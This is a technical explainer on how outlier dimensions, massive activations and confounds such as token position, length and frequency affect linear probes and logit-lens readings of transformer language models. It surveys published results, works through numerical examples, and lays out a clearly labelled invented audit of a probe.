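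Some targets change with position by definition, and these need their own baseline. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trains probes to predict how many tokens a model has yet to write. One baseline estimates the total length at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for every token written. The probe's average error was more than one token lower than this countdown's in 13 of 20 combinations of model and task. A related probe predicts the total length before the answer begins. In one combination, a baseline using prompt length and weighted word counts achieved about half of that probe's improvement over a constant guess.

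### Probing with and without the outlier dimensions

The next test is to fit a probe to the outlier dimensions alone. Accuracy near chance means they can't predict the label on their own, although they can still help a larger probe by cancelling noise in other coordinates. High accuracy means they carry information about the label, either because they track a confound or because they encode the concept.

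How well a single coordinate performs can differ between tasks within the same model. Rudman and colleagues tested the most variable coordinate of a fine-tuned Pythia-410M. It matched the full model's 91.4% accuracy on deciding whether a sentence answers a question, but scored 47.7% on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 71.9% for the full model.

The opposite test is to remove the outlier dimensions and refit the probe. Refitting matters because clipping the inputs of a finished probe also removes any noise cancellation that its other weights depend on. Removing the same number of random coordinates also helps as a comparison.

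Luo and colleagues refitted their sentiment classifiers after clipping. They also compared clipped and unclipped vectors by cosine similarity, which involves no training. The table shows the best layer in each case.

| Task | BERT | BERT, clipped | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment in two classes (trained) | 85.9% | 85.4% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| IMDB, sentiment in two classes (trained) | 86.8% | 86.4% | 91.5% | 91.6% |
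| SST-5, sentiment in five classes (trained) | 46.2% | 46.1% | 46.9% | 47.0% |
| Same word sense in two sentences (cosine) | 67.5% | 68.4% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| STS-B, sentence similarity (cosine, rank correlation × 100) | 58.6 | 63.1 | 56.6 | 60.6 |

Clipping hardly affected the trained classifiers but improved the cosine comparisons, especially for sentence similarity. Luo and colleagues had expected a trained classifier to learn to ignore the outliers when it doesn't need them. Cosine similarity has no weights to adjust, so a large coordinate always affects the result. The changes in the classifiers' accuracy are also small compared with sampling error, which is about 1.1 points for an accuracy of 86% on 1,000 test examples.

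A probe whose accuracy is unchanged after the outlier dimensions are removed may still rely on position, because ordinary coordinates can track position too. Suppose 50 of them each have a correlation of 0.3 with position, and their noise is independent. Their average has a correlation of 0.91 with position, so removing the outlier dimensions leaves the confound almost intact. Luo and colleagues could predict position almost perfectly from the lowest three layers of BERT and RoBERTa with a linear probe, but they didn't repeat this after clipping. A removal test should therefore include refitting a position probe on the remaining coordinates.

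### Norm-only and unit-length probes

A massive activation makes the norm of a hidden state very large, so a probe given only the norm will detect massive activations that occur mostly in one class. A second probe, trained on hidden states scaled to unit length, tests whether the label can still be predicted without the norm.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested probes on activations scaled to unit length and on activation norms alone, across seven models and four datasets. Scaling to unit length changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points in any of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The norm-only probes scored between 45% and 58%. For film-review sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the raw probe scored 92.5%, the unit-length probe 92.4% and the norm-only probe 53.4%.

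These results make it unlikely that the probes relied on the norm, but they don't show that the probes didn't use outlier dimensions. Suppose an outlier dimension is +10 in one class and −10 in the other, and the other coordinates have the same distribution in both. The norms then have the same distribution in both classes, so the norm-only probe performs at chance. Scaling to unit length keeps the sign of the outlier, so the unit-length probe separates the classes as well as the raw one does. Only the tests with and without the outlier dimensions would show that the probes relied on the outlier.

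### Why ordinary control tasks miss position

Control tasks test for memorization. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built one for part-of-speech tagging. They gave each word type (each distinct word) a random tag from the 45 in the real task and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the difference

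$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer. A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network probe could memorize far more, so its high tagging accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

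The control task tests whether a probe memorizes words, not whether it relies on position. In the subject–object example, the control task gives each noun a random label. Because the same noun occurs at many positions, position no longer predicts the label. A probe that reads only position might score 80% on the real task and about 50% on the control task. Its selectivity would be 30 points, higher than that of Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, even though it has learned nothing about grammar.

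The test misses a probe's reliance on frequency for much the same reason. A coordinate that tracks frequency may help a probe recognize a few very common words, but random labels break any general link between frequency and the label. Control tasks are often useless for labels that apply to whole texts, such as true and false. If each text occurs only once, its random label doesn't help a probe predict the random labels of new texts. Every probe therefore scores at chance on held-out control examples, and selectivity is just accuracy minus a constant.

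Other researchers have questioned whether control tasks measure memorization cleanly. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned weights solves the control task for every word in the training set. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. Consistent with this, Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity in ELMo's second layer (31.4) than in its first (26.0), even though accuracy on the linguistic task was slightly lower. The control task was harder in the second layer, probably because individual words are harder to identify there.

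### Selectivity in 25 models

Comparing selectivity across layers is difficult for the same reason. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani probed 25 models for a word's lexeme (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense or plural). Their control task gave each word form a random label. In BERT-base, the selectivity of the inflection probe rose from 0.35 in the first layer to 0.61 in the last. The probe's accuracy rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, so almost all of the increase in selectivity came from the control probe, whose accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.34.

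Li and Subramani describe selectivity for lexemes as close to zero, although their English results range from about 0 to 0.18. They conclude that surface correlations mostly explain the high lexeme accuracy in early layers. But this control task should give low selectivity for lexemes, because a word form nearly always determines its lexeme. A probe that recognizes "walked" can learn both the real label and the random one. The low selectivity doesn't show that the probe relied on an outlier dimension, or that the models don't represent lexemes.

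The probe was more accurate on frequent words and inflections, and most of its errors were on rare ones. An outlier dimension that tracks frequency might contribute to this difference, but the probe also had more training examples of frequent words. Training on the same number of examples of each word would separate these explanations.

Outlier dimensions didn't prevent the probes from finding inflection. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two principal components explain 50% to 90% of the variance. Inflection accuracy halfway through that model was still 0.96, compared with 0.97 in Llama-3-8B, which has much smaller activations in these data. The ridge penalty was only 0.01, so it probably did little to favour the large coordinates.

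### Shuffling labels within each position

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* takes hidden states from a model's written reasoning and inserts them, one at a time, into a run in which the model has to answer at once. Each state is labeled by whether the model then answers correctly. The model answers correctly more often with early states than with late ones, so a probe could score above chance by detecting position. A control task for position has to keep the link between position and label and break any other link between the state and its label. The study does this by shuffling the labels among states at the same position.

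A second control assigns the same random label to all states at a position, which tests how well the probe can identify positions. The table shows the average AUROC over 25 tasks.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The hidden states contain some information about position, but differences in success rate between positions raise AUROC only a few hundredths above chance. The smallest gap between a real probe and its control was 0.042, on a causal-judgement task in Qwen where the real probe's AUROC was 0.524.

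Word frequency and token type could still contribute to the probe's accuracy. At a given position, states at numbers may have the positive label more often than states at commas, and shuffling the labels breaks that link along with the link to the concept. To control for this, a researcher can shuffle labels only among states that share a position band, a frequency band and a token type. Each group needs several examples from both classes, because shuffling can't change the label in a group with only one example.

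A variant of this test takes less compute because it doesn't retrain the probe. The researcher computes the original probe's AUROC using only pairs of examples at the same position. A probe that reads only position will rank these pairs at chance.

Researchers can also write the inputs so that position is uninformative. In *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), each prompt lists 20 boxes with one object in each. One probe predicts a box's place in the list and another predicts its object. The objects are shuffled in each prompt, so position can't help the second probe.

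### Reversing the confound

A more direct test uses examples in which the confound is reversed. For the subject–object probe, the subjects could follow a long opening phrase ("After the meeting on Tuesday afternoon, the manager...") and the objects could come from very short sentences. The subjects would then appear at later positions than the objects.

The expected results are easy to calculate for a simple case in which the hidden states contain one feature for grammatical role and another for position. Within each class, both features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The class means are −1 and +1 for the role feature and −0.84 and +0.84 for the position feature. The best linear probe gives the role feature a weight of 1 and the position feature a weight of 0.84.

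| Probe reads | Position as in training | Position unrelated to role | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Position only | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Both | 90% | 78% | 59% |

The probe that uses both role and position is the most accurate on ordinary test data, but it does much worse than the role-only probe when position is reversed. An accuracy below 50% on the reversed data would mean that the probe relies on position more than role.

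Accuracy can also fall because the new sentences are unusual in other ways. To check, the researcher can write equally unusual sentences that keep the original link between position and role. If accuracy falls only on the reversed set, position is the likely cause.

Ordinary transfer between datasets is a weaker test because both datasets may have the same confound. In the chain-of-thought study, a probe trained on one task scored above chance on another in 587 of 600 pairs, in both models. The average AUROC was 0.663 in Llama and 0.630 in Qwen. Early states may well succeed more often in many of these tasks, which would help a probe that reads position. This effect seems to have been small, since shuffled-label probes transferred the same way reached only 0.518 and 0.507.

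### Intervening on the model

The most resource-intensive test changes the hidden state while the model is running. A researcher adds a multiple of the probe's direction and checks whether the output changes as expected for the concept. If the probe reads grammatical role, moving a noun's hidden state from subject towards object might change which noun the verb agrees with. Adding random vectors of the same length gives a baseline. Repeating the test with the direction's outlier entries set to zero shows whether the effect depends on them.

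If changing a hidden state along the probe's direction produces a specific change in the output, that is evidence that the direction affects the concept in the model. It doesn't prove that the probe relies on the concept for ordinary text, because the direction can mix role with position. If the output doesn't change, the result is also ambiguous, because a hidden state can contain information that the model doesn't use.

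In the chain-of-thought study, turning the last hidden state of the direct prompt towards a direction built from a question's successful and failed states raised accuracy from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. Turning it towards the average failed state lowered accuracy to 9% in Llama and 16% in Qwen. These experiments show that the hidden states contain information that matters for the answer. They don't test the probes, because each direction came from one question's reasoning and not from a probe's weights. When the state was turned towards the average of these directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed about the same.

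In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, the steering experiments change saved hidden states and measure the response of the probe, not of the model. If $v$ is the added vector and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the probe's weights for two inflections, adding $\alpha v$ changes the difference between their scores by

$$\alpha\,(w_a-w_b)\cdot v.$$

If this product is positive for $\alpha=1$, a large enough $\alpha$ makes the probe score $a$ above $b$. A successful flip is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses the direction.

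The study's abstract states that steering becomes less effective in middle layers whose variance is concentrated in a few dimensions, although probe accuracy remains high. The detailed results support the claim about accuracy but not the one about steering. Most models had flip rates of 0.98 to 1.00 at every depth, including models with extreme outliers in their middle layers. Only DeBERTa-v3-Large showed a clear drop, at about three quarters of its depth, and Li and Subramani list it among the models without a sharp concentration of variance.

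### When an outlier dimension carries the concept

A drop in accuracy after removing the outlier dimensions doesn't prove that the probe relied on a confound, because an outlier dimension may carry the concept itself.

Fine-tuned models provide the clearest evidence. Rudman and colleagues found that a threshold on the most variable coordinate of a fine-tuned GPT-2 classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the full model. Length, position and word frequency are very unlikely to predict sentiment that well. The result may not hold for models that haven't been fine-tuned.

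Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, argue that dimensions with large activations are interpretable units specialized for particular subjects, even in models that were not fine-tuned on the task. They averaged Gemma-2-2b-it's activations over layers for each token of a biology question. Dimension 2106 had its highest values, around 40, on tokens such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation". Dimension 1068 was highest on "the", "is" and "to", as one would expect of a coordinate that tracks token frequency.

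Dimension 334 carries information about both text length and topic. Its value was 2,048 at the beginning-of-sequence token and 324 at the next token, "The", but between 130 and 147 at words such as "biology", "Krebs" and "cellular". A probe that averages over all tokens would mostly pick up text length from this dimension. If the average excluded the first two tokens, the probe might pick up information about the topic.

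The evidence for these interpretations is suggestive but incomplete. In a set of biology questions, Roh and colleagues found that 84 of the 100 tokens with the highest values of dimension 334 were biology terms. That figure has to be compared with the share of biology terms among all tokens in the questions. The prompt also names the subject in its opening line, so topic and early position partly overlap.

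Roh and colleagues also set single dimensions to zero in every layer. When they chose the most damaging dimension for each school or university subject, average accuracy fell from 56.5% to 42.0% in Gemma-2-2b-it and from 73.3% to 22.0% in Qwen-3-8B. Some of this damage may have nothing to do with the subject, since zeroing the nearly constant massive activations of LLaMA2-7B also ruins that model. Setting each dimension to its average value instead of zero in the Gemma and Qwen experiments would show how much of the damage comes from losing information that varies with the text.

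A researcher can tell a concept from a confound by testing whether the outlier dimension still predicts the label among examples with nearly the same position, length and frequency. If it does, these three properties can't explain the prediction. If the dimension predicts the label only when these properties vary, it is acting as a confound.

### An invented audit

The table applies all eight tests to the subject–object probe. Every number is invented, and the main ones follow the two-feature example above. The original probe is 90% accurate on held-out sentences, and chance is 50%.

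| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Position, length and log frequency only | 80% | These properties predict the label, so 90% is weak evidence for grammar |
| Outlier dimensions only | 79% | They carry label information, but position could explain all of it |
| Refitted without outlier dimensions | 90% | The probe doesn't need them, but other coordinates may track position |
| Norm only; unit length | 51%; 90% | The probe doesn't rely on the norm |
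| Random label for each noun | 55% (selectivity 35 points) | Little memorization; no information about position |
| Labels shuffled within each position | 80% | The real probe reads something besides position |
| Position reversed | 59% | The probe relies heavily on position |
| Probe direction added to the running model | Verb form changes in 6% of sentences, against 5% for random directions | No sign that the model uses this direction |

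A researcher who ran only the norm, selectivity and removal tests would probably have accepted the probe. The shuffled labels and the reversed sentences together show that it reads both grammatical role and position. Removing the outlier dimensions would not stop the probe from reading position, because once refitted it can still get position from other coordinates.

The better remedy is to refit the probe on sentences where subjects and objects appear at the same positions. In the two-feature example, the new probe gives position no weight and scores 84% on all three test sets. This accuracy is 6 points below the original, but it measures how well the probe can read grammatical role.

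## What outlier dimensions do to a logit-lens reading

A probe can learn a small weight for an outlier dimension that doesn't improve its predictions, but the logit lens has no learned weights of its own. It applies the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer, though both were trained on the hidden states of the last layer. If the intermediate layer has an outlier dimension that the last layer lacks, the resulting word list may reflect that dimension more than the text.

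### One large coordinate, two effects

Under RMSNorm, the logit of token $v$ is the sum of the terms $g_k\,h_k\,W_U[v,k]$ over all coordinates $k$, divided by $\mathrm{RMS}(h)$. A large coordinate changes this logit through the divisor and through its own term in the sum. The divisor is the same positive number for every token, so it can't change their order. A larger divisor moves all the logits closer to zero, which flattens the probabilities as a higher sampling temperature would. The coordinate's own term can change the order, because tokens have different weights on that coordinate.

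Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates of size 1 and every gain is 1, so the RMS is 1. Suppose also that word A leads word B by 10 logits, which makes A about 22,000 times as probable. If one coordinate rises to 1,000 and both words have the same weight on it, the RMS rises to about 15.7 and A's lead falls to 0.64 logits, which makes A less than twice as probable as B. If B's weight on that coordinate is instead 0.01 higher than A's, the difference adds $0.01\times 1000/15.7=0.64$ to B's logit, and the two words tie.

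| Value of the large coordinate | RMS | A's lead from the other coordinates | B's gain from the large coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 15.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 156 | 0.064 | 0.64 |

The last column stops growing because no coordinate can be more than $\sqrt{4096}=64$ times the RMS. Beyond about 1,000, a larger value barely changes the outlier's own term but keeps shrinking the other terms. Once a single coordinate dominates, the lens can produce only two word lists, the tokens with the largest weights on that coordinate if its value is positive and those with the smallest weights if it is negative.

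The two effects show up in different measures. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the logit lens for non-experts, describes the usual display as a grid of layers and token positions. Each cell shows the most probable token, along with its probability, its rank or the entropy of the distribution. The divisor changes the probability and the entropy but not the rank. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activation at the first period shrinks after layer 30. The top token's probability at that period would therefore rise suddenly in the last layers, even if every other coordinate stayed the same.

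### What the gain and LayerNorm change

A small gain can nearly remove an outlier's own term, but it leaves the divisor as large as before. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* describes a model in which coordinate 304 is large at nearly every token. Most of the model's gains are close to 1, but the gain for coordinate 304 falls as low as 0.004. In the example above, that gain would cut the outlier's push towards B from 0.64 to 0.003. A would still lead by only 0.64 instead of 10, so the lens would rank the words correctly but greatly understate the model's confidence.

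The same paper proves a limit on the size of the normalized vector. If the outlier makes up a fraction $r$ of the hidden state's length, and its gain is at most $\epsilon$ times the largest gain $g_{\max}$, then the root mean square of the normalized vector is at most

$$g_{\max}\sqrt{1-r^2+\epsilon^2r^2}.$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.998, so with $\epsilon=0.004$ the limit is about 6% of $g_{\max}$. The paper concludes that such a coordinate mainly sets the scale of the others.

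That result comes from the normalization layers inside the model, but the lens uses the final one, whose gain may be very different. Macocco and colleagues looked for coordinates of Pythia-12B whose final gain or bias is more than three standard deviations from the mean. Sixteen of the 52 coordinates with such a gain were outlier dimensions of the last layer, as were 20 of the 39 with such a bias. They conclude that the final normalization helps make these coordinates large. A coordinate can therefore look ordinary in the raw hidden state and become an outlier when the lens applies the gain, so ranking coordinates by $g_kh_k$ is safer than ranking them by $h_k$.

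LayerNorm adds two complications. Let $a_{vk}=g_kW_U[v,k]$, and let $\bar a_v$ be the average of $a_{vk}$ over all coordinates. The logit is then

$$\mathrm{logit}_v=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\sum_k (a_{vk}-\bar a_v)\,h_k+\sum_k\beta_kW_U[v,k],$$

where $\epsilon$ is again the tiny constant in the normalization. The subtraction of the mean appears as $\bar a_v$. An outlier of 1,000 among 4,096 coordinates raises the mean by about 0.24, and LayerNorm subtracts that amount from every coordinate. As a result, the outlier can separate two words that have the same weight on it. If their average weights differ by 0.001, the outlier adds 0.064 to the gap between them.

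The bias $\beta$ matters more. Its contribution to each logit doesn't depend on the text, and LayerNorm adds it after the division, so a large divisor doesn't shrink it. Suppose the bias favours B by 1 logit. Without the outlier, A's lead falls from 10 to 9. With an outlier of 1,000, the hidden state gives A a lead of only 0.64, so adding the bias puts B ahead by 0.36. The divisor can therefore change the ranking under LayerNorm, even if every word has the same weight on the outlier.

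### From GPT-2 to GPT-Neo

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, which applied it to the largest GPT-2 model, with 48 layers and 1,600 coordinates. In the earliest layers the top words were often nonsense. Further up they were usually the right kind of word, and by the middle layers they were often close to the final prediction. After "GPT-3, an aut", for example, the lens first gave "oreceptor" and then the correct "oregressive". The post's plots used LayerNorm without its learned gain and bias, so they can differ from plots made with later implementations wherever an outlier dimension has an unusual gain.

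The post also suggests that the method works because blocks only add to the hidden state, so its coordinates are unlikely to change from one layer to the next. If they rotated at every layer, the model could still make the same predictions, but the lens would return nonsense.

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on other models and found that it failed on the GPT-Neo family. Running the model's last block on the intermediate state before decoding helped only partly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows a sample text on which even this modified version gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

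Belrose and colleagues found a different failure in BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of the layers, the top token was often the one the model had just read rather than a plausible next one. A single outlier dimension can't cause this because it pushes token scores along one fixed ranking, so it can't favor "dog" after "dog" and "river" after "river". A more natural explanation is that the token's input embedding remains in the residual stream and the unembedding matrix turns it back into the same token. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both input and output, which should make this repetition easy, yet nostalgebraist almost never saw it there.

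Other errors look more like the effect of an outlier. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large set of texts and compared them with the model's own averages, using the KL divergence

$$\sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Here $p(v)$ is the model's average probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the lens's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A divergence of 4 bits means that the lens's probability for the tokens the model predicts is, on geometric average, about one sixteenth of the model's. By comparison, the average predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

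A large divisor alone could produce a bias of this size by flattening the lens's distribution, even if the lens doesn't strongly favour particular wrong words. If the lens gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability, and the model's average distribution had an entropy of 11 bits, the divergence would be $\log_2 50{,}000-11$, or 4.6 bits. Belrose and colleagues didn't test for this effect.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found a pattern in Pythia-6.9B that fits a nearly flat reading. In the early layers, the logit lens gave frequent words far too little probability when averaged over many passages, and most of its top words came from outside the 1,000 most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these less common tokens dominate simply because there are tens of thousands of them, as one would expect if the top word were close to random.

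### Drift without the outliers

Belrose and colleagues also examined how the hidden states of Pythia-12B change with depth. For each pair of layers, they compared the covariance matrices $A$ and $B$ of the hidden states by

$$\frac{\langle A,B\rangle}{\|A\|\,\|B\|},$$

which is the cosine similarity of the two matrices when each is written out as one long vector. Two outlier dimensions enter at layer 4 and dominate the comparison from there on.

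A single outlier coordinate can dominate the similarity between two layers. Pythia-12B's hidden states have 5,120 coordinates. Suppose they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1 in one layer, and the next layer is identical except that one coordinate has a variance of 10,000. The similarity is only 0.02, although 5,119 coordinates haven't changed. If both layers have that outlier in common, their similarity can be above 0.999 even when the other coordinates are unrelated.

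When Belrose and colleagues removed the two outlier dimensions, the sharp break at layer 4 became a smooth change. Two layers' covariances were less similar the further apart the layers were, and the last layer often differed sharply from the one before it. This representational drift persists without the outliers, so clipping the two dimensions would not make an early hidden state resemble the vectors that the unembedding matrix normally receives.

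The comparison is of covariances, not word lists, so it doesn't show what share of the bad readings the outliers cause. Nobody seems to have measured how much clipping the two dimensions improves the logit lens on Pythia-12B.

The logit lens also introduces an error when the additions of the later blocks don't average to zero, because it leaves out a constant that the model relies on. This happens in LLaMA2-7B, where the late layers cancel the massive activations. The error involves neither covariance nor drift. Belrose and colleagues make the general argument and correct the error with a learned constant in the tuned lens.

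### Common words in the last layer

Part of this missing constant could come from last-layer outlier dimensions, most of which are not outliers in earlier layers. Macocco and colleagues set these dimensions to zero in eight models and had each model predict the next word for 50,000 Wikipedia passages. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Accuracy without them | Distinct words predicted | Distinct words without them |
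|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In most of the models, removing the outliers made the predictions more varied and shifted them towards rarer words. In StableLM-12B, it made them less varied and shifted them towards more common words, and in OPT-13B it had little effect.

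Macocco and colleagues then split each logit into the part from the outlier dimensions and the part from the rest. When Pythia-12B predicted a very common word such as "the", its 36 outlier dimensions contributed about as much to that word's logit as the other 5,084 coordinates combined. When the model predicted "States", the outliers still added about 5 to the logit of "the", but the other coordinates added more to the logit of "States". The outliers thus act much like a constant bonus for common words, which the other coordinates must outweigh when a rarer word fits better.

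At the last layer, this bonus is part of the model's real prediction, and removing it makes the reading less accurate. At an early layer, most of the coordinates that supply the bonus are not yet large, so the logit-lens reading would omit much of it. This could help explain why Gupta and colleagues found too little probability on frequent words in the early layers. However, the two studies used Pythia models of different sizes, and neither tested the connection. A test could add the average last-layer values of the outlier dimensions to early hidden states and check whether common words return to their normal probability.

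Some of the values in outlier dimensions come from individual neurons. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, ran GPT-2 medium on 100 factual prompts and examined the second matrix of the feed-forward blocks. In each of the last six layers, at least one of the 4,096 neurons was among the 100 most active more than 85% of the time. These neurons have a few exceptionally large output weights, which contribute to the outlier dimensions. When they decoded the neurons' output vectors with the logit lens, at least one vector in each layer decoded to function words. The decoded distributions were also flatter than usual, so Katz and Belinkov suggest that the neurons add something like a constant bias.

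In the same study, Katz and Belinkov applied the lens to the hidden state before and after the normalization at the start of a block. Words such as "the", "a" and "not" lost the most probability, while content words such as "Microsoft" and "subsidiaries" gained the most. A low gain on outlier dimensions that favour function words would have this effect, but they didn't examine the gains of those dimensions separately. Readings taken before and after a block's normalization therefore aren't comparable, even within the same layer.

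### Sink signals and the weakest directions

Massive activations at attention sinks pose a different problem, because they may lie in the directions where the unembedding matrix $W_U$ has the least effect on the logits. These are the directions with the smallest singular values in the singular value decomposition of $W_U$. The decomposition gives a set of perpendicular directions in the hidden state, and each singular value measures how far a step of length 1 in its direction moves the logits of the whole vocabulary.

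*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) applied this decomposition to three LLaMA2 models after folding the final gain into $W_U$. One singular value was much larger than the others, and a token's position along the corresponding direction closely followed its frequency. Shifting a hidden state along this direction therefore raises or lowers the logits of common words as a group.

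Cancedda mainly studied the other end of the spectrum, the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. In LLaMA2-13B, the feed-forward block of layer 3 adds a very large vector to the first token, and nearly all of it lies in these weakest directions. The vector stays until the last few layers, which erase it and write the model's prediction.

Cancedda removed these directions after various layers and measured how well the model predicted text. This hurt its predictions much more than removing the same number of random directions. Cancedda then swapped the removed parts between texts, which changes every token except the first, since the first token's state is the same in every text. With the swap, the weakest 5% were no longer especially important, but they were again when Cancedda filtered only the first token. In these middle layers, then, the weakest directions matter mainly because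 they keep the attention sink working.

For the logit lens, this suggests that the massive activation at the first token acts mostly through the divisor. It should affect the ranking less than its size implies, but it may still determine the order. In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive activations together have a length of about 2,970, and the median size of the other coordinates is about 0.2. If the weights of the other 4,094 coordinates have random signs, their contributions add up to about $0.2\times\sqrt{4094}\approx 13$ times a typical weight. The massive activations would therefore dominate the ranking unless the weights in their direction were below about 0.4% of a typical weight. Cancedda shows that the directions are weak, but doesn't establish that the weights are below this threshold.

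Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives a good reason not to discard the weakest directions before decoding. In ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, Xu replaced the final hidden state's component in the weakest 5% of directions with an average from other texts, and compared this with changes of the same length in random directions. In every model, the changes in the weakest directions moved the logits less but, on average, changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

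Xu explains the result with the sentence "She poured the milk into the ...", where both "cup" and "glass" are likely. Raising both logits equally doesn't affect the choice between them, but a small change in the difference between the logits can reverse it. The singular value is calculated with equal weight on all tokens, and most of the vocabulary has no chance of coming next. Words that could fill the same place may differ mainly in directions where the vocabulary as a whole varies little. Xu compared the two most probable words for each text and found that the weakest 5% of directions held several times 5% of the difference between them.

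The effect varied across texts. The probabilities changed more than in the random comparison in only 47% to 68% of texts, depending on the model, and the 10% of texts with the largest excess loss accounted for most of the total. The average effect persisted when Xu removed the 16 coordinates with the largest mean square or variance, so outlier dimensions don't explain it.

Cancedda's and Xu's results are compatible because they concern different places in the model. In the middle layers, the weakest directions carry the signal that makes the first token an attention sink. In the final hidden state of an ordinary token, they help determine which of the leading candidates ranks highest. Xu didn't test whether they also do this in earlier layers, which logit-lens users would need to know.

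A flat distribution isn't always an error. Xu cites earlier work on "entropy neurons", which write into the weakest directions and change the model's confidence through the divisor of the final normalization. Flattening in the last layer is part of the model's prediction, but in a middle layer it is weak evidence of how certain the model will be, because later blocks may still cancel the large value.

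### Checking a reading

The easiest precaution is to skip sink tokens, using the same norm filter as for a probe. Similarity to the first token is a poor substitute for this filter. Cancedda found that later tokens in LLaMA2-13B that consistently draw attention had hidden states with almost no similarity to the first token's. From about layer 13, however, an unusually large part of each of these states lay in the weakest directions.

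Skipping tokens doesn't help with outlier dimensions that are large at most tokens. In Qwen3-235B, *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports values above 1,000 in coordinates 1423 and 1806 at the first token, but coordinate 1423 is also large at most other tokens. Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS have no prominent massive activations, but both have coordinates that are persistently larger than the rest.

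For the remaining tokens, one can list how much each coordinate contributes to the top word. The raw contribution can mislead, because a coordinate that adds 5 to every logit has no effect on the probabilities. It is better to compare the lens's top word $v$ with a rival $u$, such as the word that the model finally predicts. Under RMSNorm, coordinate $k$ contributes

$$c_k=\frac{g_k\,h_k\,(W_U[v,k]-W_U[u,k])}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}$$

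to the lead of $v$ over $u$. If a handful of outlier dimensions provide most of the lead, the top word depends on them. Their sum matters as well as their individual sizes, since large contributions can cancel. In OPT-13B, the contributions of the four outlier dimensions add up to almost nothing. Under LayerNorm, $a_{vk}-\bar a_v$ takes the place of $g_kW_U[v,k]$, and the bias needs a separate line in the list.

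A more direct check is to change the outlier in a saved copy of the hidden state and decode again. The result depends on the replacement value. In a variant of the earlier example, B's weight on the outlier exceeds A's by 0.012, which is enough to put B ahead. The outlier is 1,000 at this token, and it averages 950 in this layer and 5 in the last layer.

| Outlier in the decoded state | A's lead over B |
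|---|---|
| Unchanged (1,000) | −0.13 |
| Average of this layer (950) | −0.09 |
| Average of the last layer (5) | 9.9 |
| Clipped to zero | 10 |

Replacing the outlier's value with this layer's average removes only what is specific to the token. B is still the top word, so the reading doesn't depend on how the outlier varies with the text. Clipping removes the constant part too, and the top word changes, so the constant part was responsible. Belrose and colleagues prefer averages to zeros when they remove directions from a running model, because the model may depend on a constant value there. For the lens, the last layer's average is usually the more sensible constant, since the unembedding matrix normally receives that value.

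Clipping can also remove real information. Repeating the test at the last layer can reveal this, because the unaltered reading there is the model's own prediction. If clipping a coordinate there changes many top words, as it would for the outliers of Llama-3-8B, the model uses that coordinate to predict, and a clipped reading from a nearby layer is less reliable. Clipping the same number of random coordinates provides a baseline.

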